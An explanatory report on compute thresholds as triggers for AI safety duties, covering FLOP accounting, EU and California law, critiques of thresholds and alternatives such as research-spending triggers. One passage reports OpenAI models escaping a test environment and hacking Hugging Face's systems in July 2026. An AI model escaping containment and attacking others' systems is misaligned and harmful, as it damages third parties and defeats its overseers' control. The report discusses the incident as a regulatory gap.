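# Compute thresholds as triggers for AI safety duties, insurance and training limits

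## Training compute, thresholds and the duties attached to them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a law, treaty or company policy places extra duties on the developer. According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first working example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The two most important legal thresholds are now 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026 (National Law Review, *Client Alert*, 2026). Some proposals would attach much heavier duties to a threshold, including compulsory insurance and a ban on the largest training runs.

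### Operations, speed and scale

A computer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes simple arithmetic, mostly adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Training compute is like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s is like its speed. News reports often write "FLOPs" for the total, which is easy to confuse with FLOP/s. The difference matters in law because Executive Order 14110 also set a reporting threshold in operations per second, which applied to anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster, regardless of how they used it.

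An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, can carry out 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days, which would come to 6 or 7 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. The usual estimate is only about 2 × 10^25, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

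The table lists one model for each step from 10^22 to 10^27. The figures for the two OpenAI models come from the law-journal article, and the rest come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute.

| Training compute | Example |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A smaller model of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, about 2 × 10^22 |
| 10^23 FLOP | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, above 10^23 |
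| 10^24 FLOP | Meta's Llama 3 70B, just under 10^25 |
| 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI's GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 FLOP | No model with a published estimate |

Each row represents ten times as much computation as the row above it. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the frontier moves down one row roughly every seventeen months. Amounts of compute that were once at the frontier soon become common. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month.

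The compute estimates in the higher rows are less certain than they look, because developers often publish too little for outsiders to calculate the total training compute. Epoch AI then infers it from the model's test scores. Estimates made this way can't serve as evidence that compute predicts test scores.

The bottom row is the most doubtful. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), a December news item, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations without naming a model or a method. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 of today's chips. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has an open question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 operations before June 2027.

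### Why regulators count compute

The case for counting operations starts from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and a model's loss, the error in its predictions. As compute grows, together with the number of parameters and the amount of data, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Lower loss has tended to go with greater ability at real tasks, plausibly because a model cannot predict the last line of a sum or a proof very well without learning some arithmetic or logic. Ability improves less smoothly than loss, however. In the GPT-3 family, performance on arithmetic stayed close to zero in the smaller models and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scaling laws also mainly describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave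 as an assistant, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. More compute has therefore tended to mean more capability, with exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, in Epoch AI's estimate, because the company had shifted its effort to the later stages.

Regulators like training compute mostly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers have good reason to make that estimate, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips at about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming a rental price they call optimistic and leaving out staff and experiments. An authority can therefore learn of a model before it exists and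 ask for protection against theft during the run. Other measures come too late for that, since a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to test and the number of users is unknown until after release.

Compute thresholds also have some lesser advantages. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer that reduces its training compute to stay below the threshold normally gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular test with little loss of capability. And because training costs rise with compute, a high enough threshold doesn't affect university groups and small firms.

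### Triggers and duties

A compute threshold sets the measurable point at which a duty applies. What the duty requires is a separate choice, and arguments about thresholds often confuse the two. Executive Order 14110 attached the same reporting duty to two thresholds, 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The AI Act has a threshold ten times lower than the order's main one and more extensive requirements, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how burdensome a rule is. When David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller developers, the force of his objection depended on what a developer at 10^25 would have to do, since buying an insurance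 policy is a very different burden from filling in a form.

A law can combine a compute threshold with other criteria. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that pass the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The lightest duty is notification. Under the executive order, a company had to tell the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model above the compute threshold. The next lightest is testing, which requires the developer to find out what the model can do and report the results. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Capability evaluations are more systematic and measure what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Neither notification nor testing obliges the developer to change the model.

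A duty to adopt safeguards may concern the model's behaviour, such as refusing requests for help with a weapon, or the security of its weights, the parameter files that a thief could copy and run. Compulsory insurance requires the developer to hold cover for harm to others as a condition of continuing. The premium adds to the project's cost, but the developer still decides whether to go ahead.

A permit requirement lets the government decide whether a developer may train or deploy a model. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, an American proposal, would have asked developers of lower-compute models to register in advance and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and wait for a permit before training or deployment. Something like a permit has since been used in practice, but without a compute threshold. In June 2026 the White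 House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and officials were to approve access customer by customer in the meantime, according to press reports collected in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026). Worry about cyberattacks drove the decision. The heaviest duty is a ban on all training above some amount of compute, with narrow exceptions. Proposed exceptions include a multinational safety consortium and runs with strong evidence of safety.

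This order ranks duties by how much of the decision they take away from the developer. Ranking them by cost could produce a different order, since a permit that an office grants within a week may be cheaper than a large insurance premium.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford distinguish thresholds by what they measure, and argue that each measure suits a different purpose. A compute threshold measures the input to training, and is used to identify models that deserve a closer look and perhaps some early precautions, such as tighter security.

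A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a paper from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Koessler and colleagues want capability thresholds to determine when a developer must add safeguards or pause. According to the Forum, they are already the most common kind of threshold in safety frameworks, the written policies that set out which dangers developers test for and how they will respond. A capability threshold doesn't account for all of the danger, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

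A risk threshold sets a limit on the danger itself, defined by how likely a harm is and how severe. Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules say that a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk threshold for AI might say that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk is in principle the right quantity to regulate, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI, which lacks aviation's long record of failures. Koessler and colleagues therefore give risk thresholds a mostly indirect role.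 A company or regulator first states how much risk is acceptable, then traces the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and from these works out the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would become too great.

Both Oxford papers conclude that compute should be used to select models for scrutiny, not to decide which safeguards they ultimately need. Heim and Koessler reason that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each link is loose. They therefore argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. In their view, crossing the compute threshold should require a developer to notify and to test, and the test results should then determine the safeguards. They would allow a few precautions to start at the threshold, provided that the developer may drop them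 if they prove unnecessary. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the site in depth only if it does.

The claim is widespread, but its supporters are less independent of one another than the number of papers suggests. Koessler co-wrote both Oxford papers, and the Frontier Model Forum cites Heim and Koessler when it calls compute thresholds "at best" an initial filter. The claim is also an argument about good design, and no one has tested it by comparing one kind of regime with another.

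The argument against letting a compute threshold settle high-stakes decisions is most persuasive for a finished model awaiting release, when test results are available and compute adds little information. It is harder to apply before training. Koessler and colleagues count starting a large training run among these decisions, but there is no new model to evaluate at that point. The developer has test results from its previous model, a forecast, and the planned number of operations. A rule that forbids the run has to rely on one or more of these. If it relies only on the planned number of operations, it uses compute to settle the decision, which both papers say it should not do.

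## How well training compute tracks risk, and what else could serve as the trigger

A compute threshold is useful only to the extent that training compute tracks risk. Heim and Koessler, who make a detailed case for such thresholds, concede that compute is a crude measure of what a model can do and an even cruder measure of the risk it poses. They claim only that other measures are worse at identifying potentially dangerous models early. Their case could therefore fail if compute stopped tracking risk or if another measure proved better at identifying these models early.

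### The case for compute, property by property

The most important property is the correlation with risk, which Heim and Koessler explain by two effects of greater capability. Many abilities have both harmless and harmful uses, so a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an intruder to exploit. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so errors and biases do more damage even when nobody intends harm.

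Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training, and an outsider can often confirm it. Using less compute to evade the threshold usually produces a weaker model, and a high threshold exempts small developers. A count of operations also leaves less room for dispute than a test. Two competent testers may disagree about whether a model's advice on a pathogen would really have helped a beginner, but their estimates of how many operations its training took should be fairly close.

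Of compute's properties, only its correlation with risk bears on how dangerous a model is. The others make compute easy to administer, and most of them would remain if the correlation disappeared. The regulator would then have a measure that was cheap to take and available early but picked out the wrong models. Heim and Koessler allow for this possibility, writing that the worse compute becomes as a proxy, the more reason there is to add other measures to it. Most of the evidence against compute thresholds concerns the correlation with risk.

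### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that many people had instead expected a much larger successor to GPT-4. By their account, o1 performed significantly better than any other frontier model, particularly in mathematics and programming, the latter of which matters for cyberattacks. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and nearly all the other frontier developers then copied the approach.

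Reinforcement learning is awkward for a compute threshold because it can make a model much more capable while adding relatively few operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training, meaning everything a developer does to improve a model after pretraining, can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Yet fine-tuning, the part of post-training that further adjusts the model's parameters, usually took only about 1% as many operations as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many expected that share to rise.

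Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. If post-training makes up a fifth of the total, the count rises to about 6 × 10^25. If post-training improves the model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 5 to 20 would, the model performs like one pretrained with between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, but its total stays below California's threshold. This example overstates the difference between released models, since GPT-4 had post-training too. The estimates of improvement also date from before o1. Still, the example shows why adding post-training operations to the total does not solve the problem.

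Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the total. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that the later stages use few operations, and that other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would require endless re-measurement. The second argument has weakened since they wrote. The first is sound as a point about evidence, but it also means that pretraining compute explains less of a model's ability as developers shift their effort to later stages. Counting reinforcement learning may recover some of the lost correlation once developers use a lot of compute for it, but the threshold is least reliable before then, while the method takes little compute and still improves models substantially.

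### Computation spent when the model is used

The o1 model also performs better when it has more time to think about a question. This uses inference compute, the operations a model performs to answer, which counts of training compute don't include. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in an October 2024 lecture that the gain was like a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Ball and Ramakrishnan report his claim but judge, more modestly, that inference compute and the reasoning methods built on it contribute about as much to frontier capability as training compute does. Neither estimate is a measurement across the range of dangerous tasks.

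Inference compute would be hard to use as a trigger even if it could be measured perfectly, because it varies from one question to the next and depends on what the user will pay. A developer can add reinforcement learning to a training total because those operations happen once, before release. With inference, an attacker with a large budget could get better work out of a model than a safety tester with a small budget got out of the same model.

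Groups of models raise the same difficulty. Developers increasingly divide a task among many copies running in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why a system of dozens or hundreds of small models should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article defending the thresholds, suggests that regulators could count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. Counting inference compute would mean predicting how people will use a model before anyone has used it, and the figure would no longer be available early.

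### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists it among the methods that can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. The compute used to train the smaller model counts towards a threshold, but the compute used to train the larger one normally does not. A recital in the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model). That would include the compute used to produce the larger model's outputs, which is usually a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

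OpenAI's smaller models show how capable a model can be while staying below a compute threshold. o3-mini, released a few months after the full-sized o1, matched it in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models crossed 10^26. For the earlier o1-mini, they rely on a Microsoft paper that puts its size at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that this figure may be wrong.

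How much distillation weakens a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold can still give early warning, because a dangerous ability should appear first in the large teacher model, which the threshold covers, and testing the teacher shows what smaller models may soon be able to do. Transformer defends compute thresholds as a way to notice abilities when they first emerge, and sets aside what to do once they have spread. The warning fails if the teacher was itself below the threshold, or if its developer is in a country without the rule. A threshold does little to control who has a dangerous ability, because the distilled copies fall below it.

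### Narrow models that are dangerous at low compute

Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new sequences with a desired property. Their danger comes mainly from what they learn and what a user can make with it, so they may need close attention at a level of compute that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. For this reason, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for such models.

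A run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used, an amount many university laboratories can afford. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous biological model therefore also covers small developers, so compute loses one of its main practical advantages as a trigger.

Heim and Koessler respond that compute thresholds are for general-purpose models and that other rules should deal with specialised ones. This is reasonable, but those other rules would still need a trigger. The executive order used one that combined an amount of compute with a kind of training data. Even that doesn't account for models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful autonomous model that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test on its own but be dangerous when combined with the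 other.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the Hugging Face attack

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is more direct evidence than a parameter count in another company's paper, because it comes from inside the developer. But McCandlish gave no figure for any model and no accounting method, so it is unclear whether he counted reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the claim.

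The word "most" also leaves open whether the strongest models Anthropic released are below 10^26. If they are, the threshold is missing what it was meant to find. If they are above it and the models below are mainly small, cheap versions, the threshold is working roughly as intended. The statement is also compatible with the International AI Safety Report 2026, which, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, says that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, because the largest runs can be above a threshold while most releases are below it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that American bills often use a high training threshold, so the question matters outside California too.

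McCandlish also cited California's November 2026 report on AI safety, which found that the 10^26 threshold alone had kept incidents like the Hugging Face attack out of scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the attack to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released, according to the broadcaster KQED. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

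If compute was the reason the law did not apply, this is a much more serious failure than a small model doing well at mathematics, because the models had already broken into another company. But the reason may have been something else. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and a reporting threshold can concern harm as well as compute. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill behind the law defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in could fall short of that regardless of how much compute was used to train the models.

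The two explanations call for different changes to the law. It would need a lower compute threshold if the model was trained with too little compute to be covered, and a lower damage threshold if the attack did too little damage. SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same 10^26 compute threshold, so if the attack was out of scope because of compute, that bill probably would not have covered it either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the law and SB 1047, believes the governor should have signed the earlier bill.

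Beyond a new threshold, the report's recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### The critique from Hooker and Cohere

The best-known general critique of compute thresholds is a 2024 essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere summarised the argument for policymakers in a primer the same year. According to the primer, thresholds work well where the measured quantity leads fairly directly to the harm, as with low birth weight in medicine or the risk of collision with obstacles near airports. For a compute threshold to work, compute has to predict capability and capability has to predict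 risk, and Cohere considers both connections weak.

The primer points to ways of improving capability without extra training compute. Developers can remove duplicates and poor examples from the training data, give a model tools, or let it look up documents. New designs can also help, as did the transformer, an architecture invented in 2017 that led to the current generation of language models. As a result, small models regularly beat much larger ones. Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Researchers have also found tasks on which performance falls as training compute rises.

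These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. They rank models by parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. They also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve, not that compute makes little difference among models of the same date.

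Cohere argues that a model's risk depends partly on the contents of its training data, the setting in which people use it and the safety work done on it, none of which a count of operations reflects. It also fears that developers will concentrate on staying below the threshold, and that regulators will neglect present harms while they watch for future ones. In July 2024 Cohere also objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 has since passed both the European and the Californian one.

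Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real challenges but misdescribes the purpose of thresholds. The laws she criticises mostly use compute to decide whom to question and which models to test. Cohere itself recommends complementary measures, thresholds that change over time and clearer counting rules, all of which would fit such a system.

This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. A developer spends some time and money testing the model, finds nothing and carries on. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them and the error may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Reinforcement learning, inference compute, distillation and narrow biological models all produce this second, more serious kind of error.

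Transformer offers a more practical defence. It argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests on every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. Only the largest companies could afford them, so the critics' proposal would hurt the startups that many of them want to protect. This is a good argument for having some cheap way to decide which models to test, but it favours compute only if no other cheap measure would work as well.

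### Other triggers compared

The table sets the main candidates against the properties that Heim and Koessler claim for compute.

| Trigger | Connection with a model's danger | Known before training? | Outside check | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and weaker as methods change | Yes, as an estimate | Compute provider's records | Spares them if the threshold is high |
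| Capability evaluation | Closest, where a good test exists | No | Needs access to the model | Heavy if every model needs a test |
| Training cost | Similar to compute | Yes, as an estimate | Accounts and market prices | Spares them |
| Number of users | Reflects reach, says little about ability | No | Company's usage records | Spares most of them |
| Developer's revenue | Weak | Yes | Accounts | Spares them |
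| Developer's research spending | Indirect, through the whole company | Yes, from the budget | Accounts | Spares them |

Capability evaluations are the most closely connected with danger, but they make a poor first trigger even apart from their cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that some dangers may arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to establish. Their stronger objection is that if finding a dangerous ability triggers the law, developers have a reason not to look for one. Requiring developers to run the tests and publish the results reduces this problem, but then some other trigger is needed to determine who must test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider special duties, if cautiously drafted, for a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability.

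Training cost tracks compute closely at any given time, but the relationship changes over time. Critics of California's SB 1047 complained that its threshold of 10^26 operations would become cheap to reach and that the bill would eventually cover ordinary companies, so a later amendment added a second condition that the compute must cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, that sum buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds started close together. As chips improve, the same money buys more operations, and the cost condition exempts larger and larger models. This protects small developers but provides no protection against dangerous abilities that have become cheap to produce.

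The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows what a cost trigger has to specify. It treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as covered too if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The developer was to assess that cost reasonably, using the average market price of cloud compute when the fine-tuning began, and the dollar thresholds were to rise with inflation. Market prices matter because a developer that owns its chips pays no rent for them and could otherwise choose its own internal figure for their cost.

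A Transformer article rejects spending as a trigger because it is less closely related to performance than compute is. But the article also relies on the close correlation between compute and cost to argue that thresholds spare startups, so the two measures can't differ very much in the short run.

The number of users measures how far a failure would spread, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to identify the most widely used models. But user numbers are useless before a model is released. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased, so its count of public users would have been zero.

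A trigger could also be based on the developer's revenue or research spending. Revenue mainly indicates which developers can afford to comply, and a well-funded laboratory may train a very capable model before it sells anything. Research spending avoids that problem and is the basis of the most developed alternative to compute thresholds.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI law should apply to large developers, regardless of which models they build. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a trigger based only on compute spending.

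Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and pharmaceuticals. American law regulates drugs product by product, and a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal procedures fail, which is why much of banking law applies to the institution. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models, safeguards and the systems around them after release.

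Some of the dangers they have in mind do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such things. Rules about models would not cover this conduct, however low the compute threshold.

Company-based rules also don't need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and recombine their models, so a rule requiring disclosure at each new release must define which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a covered company would report regularly on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever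 it called the result.

The trigger should also need less frequent revision, because the list of companies spending $1 billion a year on AI research changes more slowly than training methods do. A legislator without technical training can understand the list. Within a covered company, the trigger also fixes several of the failures described above, because the law would apply to a distilled model or one improved by reinforcement learning as readily as to the company's largest training run.

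A developer could try to evade the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham reorganisation would be conspicuous. Their answer is persuasive, but research spending may be harder to measure than they suggest. Somebody would have to decide whether a data centre that serves customers by day and runs experiments at night counts as research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition also depends partly on whether a project has the "foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability. Some ambiguity would remain, even though accountants have more practice classifying mixed spending than engineers have deciding which operations count towards a compute threshold.

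The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based regulation might then be inadequate, though they think the largest developers would still need it. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A $1 billion spending threshold would miss a biological model that costs $70,000 to train even more easily than a threshold of 10^26 operations would. A company-based trigger also identifies which companies to supervise, but not which of their many models to examine first. Compute could still help with that choice.

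### What combined triggers gain and lose

The effect of combining compute with revenue depends on whether a developer must meet both conditions or either one. California's law applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a legislative committee added a $100 million revenue condition to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised it to $500 million. Under the bill, a developer that met only the compute condition still had to publish a high-level transparency report.

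Adding a condition of this kind can only narrow the law. It removes developers that could not easily bear the cost, but it leaves every weakness of the compute threshold in place. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose best model used 8 × 10^25 operations would easily meet the revenue condition but escape the heavier duties because its model is below the threshold. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would also escape them if it had nothing to sell and so no revenue. The added condition therefore suits a law that covers too many developers, whereas McCandlish's disclosure and the Hugging Face attack suggest that the main fault is covering too few.

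Joining the conditions with "or" widens the law. According to Transformer, some versions of SB 1047 would have required evaluations of models above a threshold of compute or money, or of models with similar capabilities. That last clause could cover a strong model trained with little compute, but Transformer acknowledges that it is a bit of a fudge. It is also circular, since a developer may have to test its model to find out whether the duty to test applies. If revenue alone could trigger the duty, the law would also cover large companies that do little AI research, so it would have to define the relevant activity as well as the amount.

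A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a longer list of criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in research spending or in AI revenue, training above 10^26 operations, and a staff of more than 500. The valuation and fundraising criteria help cover a wealthy laboratory that has no sales. The initiative has a separate capability requirement. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, described a proposed measure of the same general design, in which a new commission would set the capability threshold. If a developer must meet both the scale and capability requirements to be covered, it again has an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, unless the commission does the testing itself.

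Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a simpler combination, in which a law uses a model to identify a company and then regulates all of the company's risky activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step. A single training run above 10^26 operations would bring the developer's smaller models, unreleased models and security practices under the law. Anthropic would be covered if one Claude model was above the threshold, even though most were below it. A company could still escape by keeping every run just under 10^26. Adding research spending as an alternative trigger would close that gap.

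California could still make such a change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on putting the state's law into practice, lists which companies the law should cover among the early design choices. But no combination of compute, revenue and spending will reach a small developer whose model is cheap to train but dangerous. To cover that developer, a law needs a condition based on the danger itself, such as training on biological data, which the executive order singled out.

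## Counting training compute and checking the count

A law that uses training compute as a trigger, alone or together with revenue, has to define which operations count. The developer can then estimate the total from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. These two estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, but decisions about which operations to include can change the total by a factor of ten or more.

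### Two estimates of one training run

The first method starts from the model's architecture. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

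C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, this comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the training time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually 20 to 60%. Suppose the developer trained the same model on 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100, and kept them at 40% utilisation for 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds. The result is again 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

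The example resembles Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, get 3.8 × 10^25 for that model from the simple formula. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both methods, the estimates differed more, by a factor of 1.4 on average.

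The architecture formula can greatly overstate the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Suppose only a tenth of the 4 × 10^11 parameters work on any one token. The correct count is then 3.6 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25, but putting the total number of parameters into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. The hardware method avoids this mistake because the chips do no arithmetic for idle parameters.

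Lower-precision arithmetic causes more trouble for the hardware method. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the right peak speed depends on the format. If the developer had trained in 8-bit format at 40% of the higher peak, the run would have used 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and an outsider who assumed 16-bit format would have counted half that many. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree with this approach because a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

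They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces multiplications with simpler binary operations. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, which would cut the total in the example to about 10^24. But they derived the 0.16 from energy savings, and there is no obvious reason to discount operations that use less energy under a rule that counts all operations equally. California's law leaves less room for this argument, because it counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

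Counts can also differ because developers often save memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole prediction step adds about two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the total by a third. The Commission lets developers exclude this repeated work, so an estimate based on everything the chips did can be too high.

### Which operations belong to the model

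The example's count of 3.6 × 10^25 is above the European threshold and well below California's 10^26, but so far it includes only pretraining.

Ordinary fine-tuning adds little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning can take much more, and post-training used about a fifth of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. A share of one-fifth would raise the example to 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which crosses no threshold, but it would take a model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pretraining above 10^26. Erben and colleagues count both pretraining and post-training because both directly change the final model's parameters. Heim is one of Erben's three co-authors, but a year earlier he and Koessler had argued that post-training should be left out.

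A rule on reinforcement learning should also count the compute used to generate the practice attempts from which the model learns. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from that move, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include practice attempts because the attempts depend on the model's state when it makes them and would be of little use for training another model.

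To limit paperwork, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. That is generous, since R1's post-training used only about 20%. The authority could demand a full count if it suspected a risk, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about.

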